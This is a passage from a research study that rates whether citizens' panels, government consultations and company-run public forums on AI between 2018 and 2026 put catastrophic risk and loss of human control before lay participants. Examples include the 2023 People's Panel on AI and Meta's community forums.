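The baseline rating is "absent", and no exercise reached "discussed". The second claim is safer than the first. A speaker at one of the Royal Society's workshops may have made a passing reference to superintelligent machines that Ipsos MORI did not record, in which case the right rating would be "mentioned". An entire session on losing control of AI would be much harder to overlook, because organisers' reports describe what participants spent their time on. The tally only counts exercises that reached "discussed", so a missed remark would not affect it. The ratings for the juries on explanation, the Biometrics Council and the health data dialogue rest on accounts of what participants concluded, which don't reproduce the briefings. A strict rater would therefore count these three as not known and the other two as absent.

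Even if catastrophic risk was absent from all five exercises, the sample is small. If organisers at the time had included it in 45 per cent of their exercises, a random five would contain no example about 5 per cent of the time. A share that high is implausible, but mainly because of the themes of the review and what organisers wrote about their choices. The five cases add little evidence. The small baseline also makes a later change harder to establish. At least nine out of fifteen later exercises would have to reach "discussed", compared with none of the first five, for the probability of so uneven a split arising by chance to fall below 5 per cent. With eight, it would be 5.1 per cent.

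All five are also British, and their sponsors were mostly interested in data and public services. Anyone extending the baseline should start with panels held abroad, such as the global dialogue that the French organisation Missions Publiques held in 2020, and with panels whose sponsors were mainly interested in long-term risk. Those sponsors are the most likely to have commissioned any panel that discussed catastrophic risk before ChatGPT.

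## Panels and consultations around the AI summits

All five exercises from before November 2022 took place in Britain, and a year later Britain hosted the first summit on the dangers of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park. If the 2023 warnings changed what organisers asked lay people to deliberate about, that should show around that time. The summit prompted more public engagement, but the people who arranged that engagement mostly meant it to cover subjects the summit would leave out.

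### The British government's events

The British government called its preparations an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". Its partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade association techUK, the British Standards Institution and Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. The official summary, last updated on 31 October 2023, lists 24 events, most of them with ministers and some still to come. There were roundtables for chief executives, for venture capital firms and for think tanks. Ministers also met community groups, and many more people took part through online questions and answers. But the government describes no panel chosen by lot, and no event at which ordinary people studied AI together and reached a view.

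Stakeholder meetings don't count as public deliberation under the rules set out earlier, so these events are not in the tally, but they show how the government divided up the subject. The British Academy's *Roundtable Possibilities of AI for the public good Summary* explains that, because the summit focused on frontier risk, the government was engaging more widely to make sure people also discussed other important issues. The roundtable was private and brought officials together with experts from the social sciences, humanities and arts. The governments, companies and scientists invited to Bletchley thus discussed frontier risk, while everyone else helped to cover the other issues. This was a reasonable way to use a small number of seats, but it made people outside the summit less likely to get a session on frontier risk.

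Catastrophic risk came up to some extent at the events. Officials reported that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the summit's programme. Besides deepfakes, fraud and job losses, some participants raised autonomous weapons and disinformation that could incite violence during a war. But the participants were invited, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The officials saw participants' wide disagreement about AI's risks and capabilities as a reason to commission a single assessment of the evidence.

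In the summary, the public appears mainly as a source of opinions or an audience to reassure. Some participants thought engaging citizens was the way to get representative information. Others wanted the government to publicise the benefits of AI because they thought scepticism and fear were holding back its use. An official who organised a citizens' panel to publicise those benefits would have little reason to open it with a talk on extinction.

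### How the People's Panel came about

The AI Fringe, a series of events in London and around the country from 30 October to 3 November 2023, followed the same division of labour. According to its own report, it aimed to widen the discussion beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI safety. The People's Panel on AI, a group of lay people, attended the Fringe. Connected by Data organised the panel, and the research firm Hopkins Van Mil facilitated it.

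The idea came from Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director. He had listened to a podcast about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of voters studies a ballot proposal and reports on it to the rest of the electorate. He circulated a note proposing that citizens review the summit and the Fringe in a similar way. On the project page, *People's Panel on AI*, he argues that AI will affect everyone, so industry, government and elite institutions should not be the only ones shaping the debate. The organisers had six weeks to turn the note into a working panel.

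The organisers emailed 4,123 people, and 490 (about 12 per cent) said they were interested. They chose 12 of these by sortition, and 11 took part in London. This was one fewer than the smallest citizens' jury in Escobar and Elstub's figures, but the four days in London were a normal length for a jury.

A group this small can show what people say once they have learned about a subject, but not how common a view is. If one in ten people worried mainly about extinction, a random group of 11 would include none of them about 31 per cent of the time. Selection by lot also could not correct for the absence of the 88 per cent of people who had not expressed interest, who may have cared less about AI or feared it more. The organisers acknowledged that no single group can speak for the entire public.

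The main funder was the Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser. Money also came from the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and from the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. Some supporters had more than one role. Milltown Partners, which ran the Fringe, sat on the advisory group of the panel that would judge it. The Kavli Centre ran one of the events where members met scientists. The Ada Lovelace Institute sat on the advisory group and paid for the independent evaluation. Such overlaps are common in small projects, but they mean that most of the Panel's sponsors had already decided that the public debate needed to cover more than frontier risk.

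Members were to attend the Fringe, follow the summit and say what they thought the priorities for governing AI should be. This remit was easily broad enough to include catastrophic risk, but whether members discussed it depended on which sessions, speakers and documents the organisers presented to them during the week.

### What the members heard

Members met on Zoom for two hours the week before, then spent four days in London. They went to Fringe sessions on the creative industries, climate, work, elections and public participation. Between sessions they met in small groups, where they first asked about trust, privacy and the data companies use to train models. By Thursday evening they had spent "six or so hours" discussing AI, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). An hour on losing control of AI would have taken about a sixth of that time, so leaving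 it out doesn't necessarily show whether members thought it mattered.

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023) describes members trying out ChatGPT and talking one to one with scientists at the Kavli Centre's Hopes and Fears Lab on Wednesday, the first day of the summit. The scientists used AI in health, education and work, or studied its effects on truth, fairness and everyday life. Many members were surprised that ChatGPT did not have up-to-date information. When asked who the British prime minister was, it answered that as of January 2022 it was Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year before the summit. After talking to the scientists, members concluded that medical AI could not outperform a doctor where data were missing, and that its main benefit seemed to be saving time.

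A facilitator remarked that "understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful", and reported at the end of the week that several members were leaving with fewer fears. The chatbot's mistakes gave members good reason to be less afraid of it, but were weak evidence about the danger in the 2023 warnings. The open letter of March 2023 was about systems more powerful than the best one then available, and no member could try those. People who learn about AI mainly by finding faults in a current product will tend to conclude that AI is weaker than they feared, which may be true of that product but not of its successors.

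Connected by Data later wrote that some members of the Panel had arrived with no knowledge of AI, or with just uninformed "fears" about "robots taking over". This suggests that the organisers thought learning about AI would dispel fear of a machine takeover. The wording is more explicit than the RSA's remark about "alarmist concerns" after its 2018 jury, which was too vague to show that organisers held this view. But it is a passing phrase in an article defending citizens' ability to understand AI, and there is no sign that the organisers wanted to keep members from raising the subject.

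On Thursday the Panel questioned four experts about the roles of government, industry, academia and civil society in governing AI. They were Katie Arthur from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Martin Tisné from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, Abigail Gilbert from the Institute for the Future of Work, and Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London. Stilgoe has proposed judging AI by asking who will benefit, who will bear the costs and whether the technology is reversible. His last question is close to one of the concerns behind the extinction warnings, an irreversible loss of control. But none of the four was there to argue for or against the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

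The day ended with members writing a postcard from 2028, imagining that AI was going well by then. They described better health care and schooling, cheaper housing, less hunger, less screen time and more independence for people with limited mobility. One line read that because of good education about AI "the future is not frightening". In other discussions members talked about their fears and drew up red lines. AI should not deepen social divisions, abuse personal data, use profiling to discriminate, or replace human contact where human contact is best, they said. These are all present harms. At Seoul six months later, by contrast, the governments' list of things that AI must not do began with weapons and the evasion of human oversight.

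### Rating the Panel's agenda

Catastrophic risk was most likely to reach members through the summit itself. On Wednesday evening Davies wrote that they would start on the outputs from Bletchley the next day and prepare a response and review. The organisers had a printed readout from the summit, the document most likely to set out its conclusions on frontier risk, but the Panel never reviewed it as a group.

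Members did learn something about those conclusions. In Thursday's deliberation session they watched recordings of the previous day's closing plenary, where the summit's working groups reported back. Loss of control and the misuse of frontier AI each had a roundtable at Bletchley that day, so the recordings probably covered both. Members also knew the Bletchley Declaration, with its warning of catastrophic harm, well enough to comment on its comparisons of AI with nuclear power and air travel.

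The right rating for the agenda is "mentioned", because the organisers showed members material that referred to catastrophic risk but gave them no talk, session or task about it. A rating of "discussed" requires organisers to give the risk itself a session, and the session in which members watched the recordings was about the summit as an event. A second rater might still argue for "discussed" because that session was set aside for deliberation. This is the only exercise around the summits for which a different reading of the same evidence would clearly change the tally.

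The independent evaluation also supports the lower rating. It recorded a complaint from some members that they had heard little about risks. The complaint was about AI's risks in general, so it could include bias or fraud as well as extinction. It is still surprising, because the Panel met in the same week as a summit on AI safety, and members would be unlikely to make it if they had had a proper session on extinction. The evaluator was otherwise favourable, and praised the team and the Panel for their energy, flexibility and adaptability in a project that was "pushing the boundaries" of public deliberation.

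### What the members asked for

On Friday morning the members wrote their recommendations, and after lunch they presented them to an audience that included techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google. There were seven, which Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
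2. A British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, informed by roundtables of scientists, ethicists, civil society and industry.
3. Awareness-raising across society, including about risks such as addiction to social media.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, perhaps with a training fund that employers pay into.
5. A continuing national conversation on AI, for which the Panel should stay in being.
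6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something went wrong.

None of the seven recommendations refers to mass death or loss of control. Some would help against both, since a global body could restrict dangerous models and a flight recorder could reveal how one had escaped its operators, but members gave other reasons for them. In the Fringe's report, the discussion of regulation is about consequences for breaking the law, and members compared Britain unfavourably with the European Union, which was preparing binding rules. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one of them asked. Readers who know the debate on frontier AI could easily read more concern about catastrophe into the recommendations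 than members expressed.

The same morning, members reviewed how well the summit and the Fringe had represented the public's concerns. They were glad to have heard about the creative industries, education, jobs, elections, regulation and the declaration's emphasis on safety. They also appreciated hearing that not everybody thinks AI is a good idea. They wanted more on climate, the power of those who control the technology, how citizens should be involved, and current harms, particularly through social media. They also wanted more on "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

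Members criticised the week for saying too little about both present harms and catastrophic risk, so they evidently did not see the two as competing concerns, even though the summit and the Fringe had been set up to handle them separately. Their request for practical safety systems suggests that they had found remedies lacking, and the extinction statement of May 2023 had offered none. It is less clear how they had come to think of AI as a weapon of mass destruction. They may have brought the idea with them, or met it in the recordings from Bletchley or in a talk at the Fringe. The phrase does not show that they feared losing control of AI, since people can use such a weapon deliberately while fully controlling it.

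The Panel's output, rated separately on the same scale, is also "mentioned". One item in the review asked for a session on catastrophic risk, but none of the recommendations addressed the subject. The request carries more weight than the remark by the Londoner at the Royal Society's workshop who imagined machines sending off their critics, because the whole group presented it on a slide. It doesn't raise the agenda's rating, since the organisers had not planned such a session and the members asked for one afterwards.

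The main published record left out the request. The Fringe's report, published in early 2024, has a chapter on the People's Panel that Connected by Data edited. The chapter prints all seven recommendations in full and describes the challenges that members identified on trust, education, social media, work and regulation, but it doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction. It argues that the test of government policy should be whether AI delivers public good against clear public priorities, rather than "Did we prevent the worst harms?" This reflects much of what members said, and one of them had asked at the Fringe why the discussion didn't start from what was good for society. But it is hard to reconcile with the panel's request for protection against the worst harm it could name.

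The omission may have been innocent, since the report covers regulation, skills and adoption, and a review of the week's events had no obvious place in it. It still matters for the earlier period, because the ratings for three of the exercises before ChatGPT rest on published accounts of what participants concluded. If an organiser in 2023, with the extinction statement still fresh, could leave such a request out of the main report without any evident motive, an organiser in 2019 could have done the same. The People's Panel is better documented because its organisers posted a bulletin every evening.

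### An argument for leaving catastrophic risk to others

The industry chapter of the Fringe's report argues directly against putting catastrophic risk before lay people. It concedes that existential risks deserve consideration, but says that they "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". Because people form their opinions from the ordinary ways AI affects them, it says, the government should prioritize those concerns while also making provision for existential risks, and should frame AI as an evolutionary tool rather than a revolutionary force. The chapter gives the companies' collective view, and the report warns against attributing it to any one of them.

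The argument is partly sound, because members of a panel know a great deal about their own jobs, schools and doctors' surgeries, and hardly anything about whether a future model might deceive its developers. An expert at the Panel's closing session would have learned more from them about work and public services than about deceptive AI. Richard Milne of the Kavli Centre similarly said afterwards that the conversation was really about people's lives, on which they are the experts.

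The claim about influence is weaker. No individual citizen influences climate policy or nuclear weapons either, yet Climate Assembly UK deliberated on climate policy and South Koreans took part in a deliberative poll that covered nuclear weapons. Influence depends partly on what sponsors invite people to decide. The People's Panel's first recommendation was a global governing body with citizens on it, which suggests its members did not think worldwide decisions were beyond them.

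A sponsor with six hours of discussion time may reasonably spend them on the subjects lay people know most about. That would keep catastrophic risk off the agenda even if every sponsor believed the warnings. The People's Panel's agenda is therefore weak evidence of how seriously its sponsors took the risk of extinction, though it is good evidence of the role they saw for lay people.

### Seoul

South Korea prepared for the second summit, in May 2024, by consulting a group of AI experts whose job was to bring the views of Korean industry and academia into the summit's agenda (Asia Business Daily, *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms*).

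Three weeks after the Seoul summit, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened an online public vote and a contest for policy ideas, which ran from 12 June to 31 July 2024. It also planned a discussion meeting for early July. In Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Safe AI Policy Idea Contest"*, the deputy minister, Kang Do-hyun, linked these to the summit's emphasis on safe AI and promised that policy would reflect people's opinions. The summit was probably more an occasion for the exercise than its cause, because the ministry described the exercise as part of its work on a "new digital order", which goes back at least to a Digital Rights Charter of September 2023. South Korea had presented 20 policy tasks under that programme on 21 May, the day the summit opened, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite*.

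The online vote covered the opportunities and threats of AI, the direction of regulation and the government's priorities. The threats could have included catastrophe, but the ministry's announcement doesn't mention it. The contest invited ideas, and its suggested topics all concerned present harms: unequal access to AI, the ethical awareness of developers and violations of personal rights. Neither counts as deliberation, because neither brought people together for discussion.

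The results the ministry published in August probably come from this vote, since the dates match, but they could come from a separate survey. Of 765 respondents, 57 per cent thought that AI's potential benefits could outweigh its dangers, 23.7 per cent saw an even balance and 19.1 per cent expected more danger (Lokmat Times, *60 pc S Koreans say AI could bring more good than harm*, 2024). The most commonly named benefit was convenience in daily life, at 30.6 per cent (Daum, *Nearly 60% of Koreans see AI's benefits outweighing risks*, 2024). Daum presents the results as the beliefs of South Koreans in general, but if the respondents were visitors to the ministry's website who chose to vote, the figures describe only those visitors. The figures also can't show how many people feared a catastrophe, because someone who expects job losses and someone who expects extinction would both answer that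 the dangers are greater.

The meeting comes closest to a public deliberation. The ministry expected about 50 students and members of the public with an interest in AI safety, trust and ethics, and invited popular science presenters to join them. People who are already interested are not a cross-section of the population, but that doesn't disqualify an exercise here. Without a programme, however, most ratings can't be supported. The word "safety" in the ministry's title doesn't show whether catastrophic risk was discussed, and the topics of the contest suggest a focus on present harms. The rating is therefore "not known", and probably no higher than "mentioned".

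### Paris and Delhi

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the French civic platform Make.org ran an online citizens' consultation that asked for ideas on how AI could serve the public good. People on such platforms submit short proposals and vote on other people's, but they do not meet. The tally excludes the consultation because participants were not briefed on the arguments for and against.

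In any case, including the consultation would not help to show a change. Its question was open enough for a participant to propose a ban on dangerous models, but catastrophic risk would still not have been on the organisers' agenda. The question also suited the summit's emphasis on public-interest AI, and a respondent without other prompting would be more likely to think of hospitals and schools than of human extinction.

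| Exercise | Sponsor | Participants | Remit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events before Bletchley, 2023 | British government and six partner bodies | Hundreds, mostly from organisations | Opportunities and risks of AI | Not counted, as stakeholder meetings |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Connected by Data, with the Mozilla Foundation as main funder | 11, chosen by lot | Review the Fringe and the summit, and recommend priorities | Mentioned |
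| Online vote and ideas contest, South Korea, 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Anyone who responded | Safety, trust and ethics of AI | Not counted, as there was no discussion |
| Discussion meeting, South Korea, 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | About 50 expected, self-selected | Safety, trust and ethics of AI | Not known |
| Online consultation before Paris, 2024 | Run by Make.org for the summit | Anyone who responded | Ideas for AI in the public good | Not counted, as there was no briefing or meeting |

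There is no known deliberation among lay people tied to the Delhi summit of February 2026, and no known successor to the People's Panel at Seoul or Paris. Connected by Data had urged the hosts of later summits to build in a citizens' review, and several organisations have since proposed larger citizens' panels. The lack of a known exercise is weaker evidence that none took place for Delhi than for Seoul or Paris, because an English-language search could easily miss one run by an Indian state or a local organisation in one of the country's many languages. A search for one would best start with the summit's own headings of people, planet and progress, since a sponsor who wanted the hosts' attention would probably have worded the remit to match them.

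## Forums run or funded by AI companies

No company exercise since ChatGPT's release is known to have given participants a session on catastrophic risk, although one let them vote on statements about AI "taking over". A company that asks lay people for advice can change its product the following month, and it also decides whether to train a more powerful successor. The members and organisers of the 2023 People's Panel, which met alongside a summit on frontier AI, had no power over the models.

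### Questions of behaviour and questions of pace

A company can ask the public how its product should behave, for example whether a chatbot should remember earlier conversations. It can also ask whether, or how fast, anyone should build more capable systems. The open letter of March 2023 was about how fast to build them, since it called for a six-month pause.

Questions about how AI models behave can involve catastrophic risk, and questions about the pace of development can involve present harms. Whether a model should help someone design a virus is a question about behaviour, although the danger is mass death. A sponsor could cover much of the subject of the 2023 warnings without mentioning pace, by asking what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) should do when its operator tries to switch it off. People may also want slower development because they worry about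 jobs or electricity bills.

### Ranking the risks, June 2023

The exercise closest in subject to the 2023 warnings took place a few weeks after them, over two weeks in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit that designs ways for the public to steer new technologies, sponsored the exercise and ran it with 1,000 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI was a partner and, according to the non-profit's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023), served as a "committed audience", which meant joining a roundtable with participants and responding to the results. Five grant-makers funded the exercise, including the Ford Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival.

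A website showed participants two statements at a time, each describing something they might want to ensure in "making AI safe for the public", and asked which they preferred. Participants could also add their own statements. The organisers scored each statement by how often participants chose it.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44. The 92 "seed" statements covered kinds of harm, the people affected, and who should measure and reduce the risks. The organisers wanted results that could guide evaluations, the tests that developers and researchers run to find out what a model does. This purpose left room for statements about catastrophic risk, because researchers can also test whether a model seeks power or deceives its operators.

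To analyse the votes, the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. One of them, "Advanced AI", contained ten statements about dangers such as AI agents taking over or developing survival instincts. The organisers suggested that evaluations in this category could look for "existentially risky behavior". Their report does not show how many of the ten statements they wrote themselves. Participants could have written all ten, but the organisers probably supplied some, since they wrote two-thirds of the full pool. Biological weapons fell under another category, "Misuse", together with scams, hacking and surveillance.

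Advanced AI came sixth of the 15 categories by average score. The top three were oversight, understanding and governance, which are about how to deal with risks. Misuse came fourth and the accuracy of the models' answers fifth. Among the 11 categories that name a kind of risk, Advanced AI therefore came third, ahead of discrimination, social and economic effects such as lost jobs, and the category that included privacy. Participants here could weigh catastrophe against present harms, a comparison that the Ada Lovelace Institute's review could not supply.

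The ranking is still weak evidence about the public's priorities. An average depends on how well the organisers and participants worded each statement, and ten statements is a small number. The category sizes add up to 166, so some of the 136 statements must have been counted more than once. Participants also voted without a briefing. The statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" had the third-lowest score, 35, compared with 67 for the highest-scoring statement. The second-highest statement called for sufficient regulation, so participants apparently wanted rules but objected to the nuclear comparison, or perhaps to a sentence that did not grammatically complete the question.

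The organisers drew four findings from the exercise: people wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any one risk, feared relying on technology they did not understand, and worried about misuse. Advanced AI does not appear in the findings or the six recommendations. The emphasis on overreliance had a good basis, since the top statement was about it and the roundtable participants discussed it at length. But much of what those participants meant by overreliance was its effect on critical thinking and other mental skills, and the category for those effects came only twelfth. Going by category averages alone, the organisers would have recommended tests for power-seeking before tests for lost thinking skills.

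Using criteria set in advance, the organisers also removed from the vote any duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they could not act on. Their example of the last kind was a participant's statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", which was an answer about pace. At the other extreme, a statement that people should "get rid of regulations" and let AI run wild stayed in, came last, and was used as evidence that people reject a "Wild West". It is hard to see how OpenAI could have acted on one of these statements and not the other. Giving up AI altogether might have scored just as badly, but the exercise cannot show that because nobody could vote on it.

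Six participants later joined the roundtable with OpenAI. One feared that AI models would become better than people at making every decision, and that governments and others would then rely on them, which "will make us lose control over our life". This resembles the gradual handover of decisions that some people consider catastrophic, but the organisers classed it as overreliance. In its written reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed better tests. It did not discuss Advanced AI, which the recommendations had not called for.

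This agenda is rated "mentioned", assuming that at least one statement about catastrophic risk was a seed statement. People voted on the subject, but without the prior talk or discussion that the higher ratings require. The exercise is also left out of the main tally, like the online consultation before the Paris summit, because participants, apart from the six, neither studied the subject nor met. Including it would not change the number of exercises that reached "discussed".

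### OpenAI's grants and what followed

In 2023 OpenAI also paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public input on AI. The programme was mainly about method. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI*, listed Wikipedia and the voting platform pol.is among its inspirations and invited entirely new approaches. An OpenAI event that July, *In Conversation with Collective Intelligence Project* (2023), framed the subject as "how AI systems behave". The ten projects had no common agenda, so their rating is "not known", though OpenAI's framing makes a session on the pace of AI development unlikely.

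OpenAI then formed a team called Collective Alignment. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* describes the team's aim as a complete process for collecting outside views and using them to train its models. It also lists problems the ten teams had met, including recruiting people across the digital divide and turning diverse views into one coherent result. OpenAI later surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a second-hand summary, reports broad agreement with the document and some changes to it. The survey was not a deliberation, and it was again about how models should behave.

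The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks OpenAI left it unfinished. She writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". She is a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, so a programme of ten prototypes was bound to look small to her. But OpenAI's later steps support her view to some extent, since the company went from ten experiments in public participation to a survey about a document it had written itself.

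### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to follow a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to find out what constitution the public would write. The project's *Alignment Assemblies* gives the core question as "What behavioral principles does the public want AI to follow?" A representative sample of about 1,000 Americans contributed the principles, and Anthropic trained a model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than the one trained on the company's own constitution.

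This is the clearest case of public input being used to train a model. It also shows why a company might prefer questions about behaviour, because engineers can train a model on a principle and researchers can then measure whether the model changed.

Since the question was open, a participant could have proposed that AI must never harm humanity or resist human control. It is not known whether anyone did, or whether Anthropic offered any material on catastrophic risk. The exercise may also fail the test for deliberation, because people could contribute principles without learning about the subject or discussing it. It cannot count as a deliberation on the pace of AI development, because the question assumed that companies would keep building AI.

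Anthropic's later consultations did not build on this one. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Participants did not talk with one another, and all of them already used Claude, so people who avoid AI out of fear could not take part. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore writes that a small internal team drafted it with comments from the model and a few outside experts, and she urges the company to open the next revision to the public.

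### Meta's forums

Meta has held more deliberations than any other AI company, and its forums best meet the usual standards. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment on its virtual reality platform. On 28 and 29 October 2023, the weekend before the Bletchley summit, it ran a forum on generative AI with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy.

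*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum as a deliberative poll with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, about one in eleven of whom took part. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys before and after the forum without deliberating, to help separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. Participants met by video. An advisory committee had checked their briefing, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals.

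All 38 proposals on the agenda concerned how chatbots should behave. They covered 12 questions, such as which sources a chatbot should use, whether it may discuss offensive topics, how human it should seem, and whether users may have romantic relationships with it. After deliberating, between 78 and 88 per cent of participants in each country accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations if it told users and let them delete the history. Support for using past conversations without telling users fell in every country, including from 44 to 34 per cent in the United States.

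None of the 12 questions touched on mass death or loss of control, and the rating is "absent". Participants also gave their views on eight general statements about chatbots, covering efficiency, wrong answers, privacy, bias, creativity, fake news, loneliness and students' ability to think. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Chang and colleagues present this as the considered view of representative samples, but the participants had considered little besides chatbots. The figures can't show whether participants would have become more or less positive after hearing a signatory of the extinction statement and one of its critics.

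Meta's next forum, in October 2024, dealt with AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) gives two questions, one about how agents should offer users "proactive, personalized experiences" and the other about how agents and users should interact. A copy of Meta's *Community Forums* page gives a total of 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, whereas Landemore puts the number above 1,000. The forum's rating for catastrophic risk is "not known, probably absent", because the questions, like those of 2023, suggest the topic was absent, but the briefing could have mentioned wider dangers.

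Meta's forums moved from virtual reality to chatbots to agents, following what the company was developing. This fits the description in Democracy Technologies, a publication on digital participation, of forums meant to collect public views on pressing questions about Meta's products. Meta would probably not have asked 1,545 people about chatbots in 2021, so ChatGPT and its rivals did change the agenda, but there is no sign that the 2023 extinction warnings did.

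### The industry-wide forum and the exercises of 2026

In November 2025 Stanford's lab ran a similar deliberative poll of 503 people from the United States and India for six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use agents, and where users "see the most value" in them. The second question assumes that agents have value. The Collective Intelligence Project designed a round of its Global Dialogues together with this forum.

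The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and that some of them answered participants' questions. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them in medicine or finance, but became more open to it if the agent protected privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

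Meta files the demand for approval under "human oversight", so raters could mistake it for concern about losing control of AI. In the forum, it meant that an agent should check with its user before actions such as making a payment. Neither the guiding questions nor the published findings mention an irreversible loss of human control. The rating is again "not known, probably absent", because the briefing could have mentioned it in passing.

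OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six sponsors. PayPal and DoorDash mostly use AI in their own services, so a question about how fast to build more capable models would have been about something they don't control. That explanation doesn't apply to Microsoft or Meta, which develop models themselves.

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced another industry-wide forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. No results are known yet. The forum's rating should depend on whether the broader scope includes what agents might do against their operators' wishes, or only more kinds of tasks. The lab also held a symposium in July 2026, but the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* shows that this was an invitation-only meeting where industry and experts, not lay people, discussed trust, AI literacy and the obstacles to using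 AI.

| Exercise | Company's role | Participants | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk prioritisation, June 2023 | OpenAI, as "committed audience" | 1,000 Americans | What people want to make sure of to keep AI safe | Mentioned, but not counted, as there was no briefing |
| Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | OpenAI, as funder | Those recruited by ten teams | Ways of collecting public input | Not known |
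| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic, as partner | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot's behaviour | Not known, and may not count as deliberation |
| Community Forum, October 2023 | Meta, as sponsor | 1,545 in four countries | Principles for chatbots | Absent |
| Community Forum, October 2024 | Meta, as sponsor | 887, or over 1,000 by another account | How agents should serve and interact with users | Not known, probably absent |
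| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | Six companies, as sponsors | 503 in two countries | How people should use agents | Not known, probably absent |

The table may be missing a Google project. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) lists Google with Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. Google's project would need its own rating.

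### Who was asked about pace

None of these exercises is known to have asked lay people whether or how fast companies should build more capable AI, though pollsters have. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one American survey in which 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place, and another in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Respondents to both surveys answered without studying the question first.

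Executives and officials have meanwhile been discussing the pace of AI development among themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Later that month company leaders signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation at the White House. Austin objects that company leaders and a few officials are making these decisions in private, with no political accountability. She quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". This is a judgement about acceptable risk that engineering knowledge cannot settle, and citizens' juries have long considered such questions in other fields.

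### The case for narrow questions, and its limits

The companies and their partners have given sensible reasons for asking about AI behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project aimed its risk exercise at concrete decisions that the results could influence, and chose evaluations because they were specific enough to act on. Meta described its subjects as "difficult tradeoffs with no simple answers", where ordinary users' preferences are evidence. People can say whether a model should reveal that it is a machine without understanding how it works. Participants can reach a view on such questions over a weekend, and engineers can implement it.

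Companies have also argued that the larger questions belong to governments. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* notes that OpenAI described its grants as a complement to government regulation and called for strong public oversight, and that Meta took a similar position on its forums. On this view, a company that held its own assembly on the future of AI would be claiming authority it should not have. This argument has some force, because the company would choose the briefing, the experts and the options, and could then present the result as the will of the public.

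Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's public engagement programme, proposes a different division of roles in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). The public would define values and priorities, while experts would carry them out and handle matters beyond public view, such as national security. Much of the debate on catastrophic risk concerns weapons and national security, so this division could keep those topics from the public even under an ambitious system of consultation. Rose says many people saw the first wave of exercises as "nice to have", and that companies and governments could easily keep them apart from their main decisions.

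The practical argument is a good reason for leaving out the pace of the whole industry, which no single company controls. It is a weak one for leaving out catastrophic risk in general, because a company can ask about dangerous behaviour in the same form as its other questions. Meta's participants judged whether a chatbot should be unpredictable and edgy. They could as easily have judged how far a chatbot should go in answering questions about viruses, or whether an agent may ever work around a human who tries to stop it, and engineers could have applied the answers. A company could even ask about its own pace, for instance which test results should make it delay a release.

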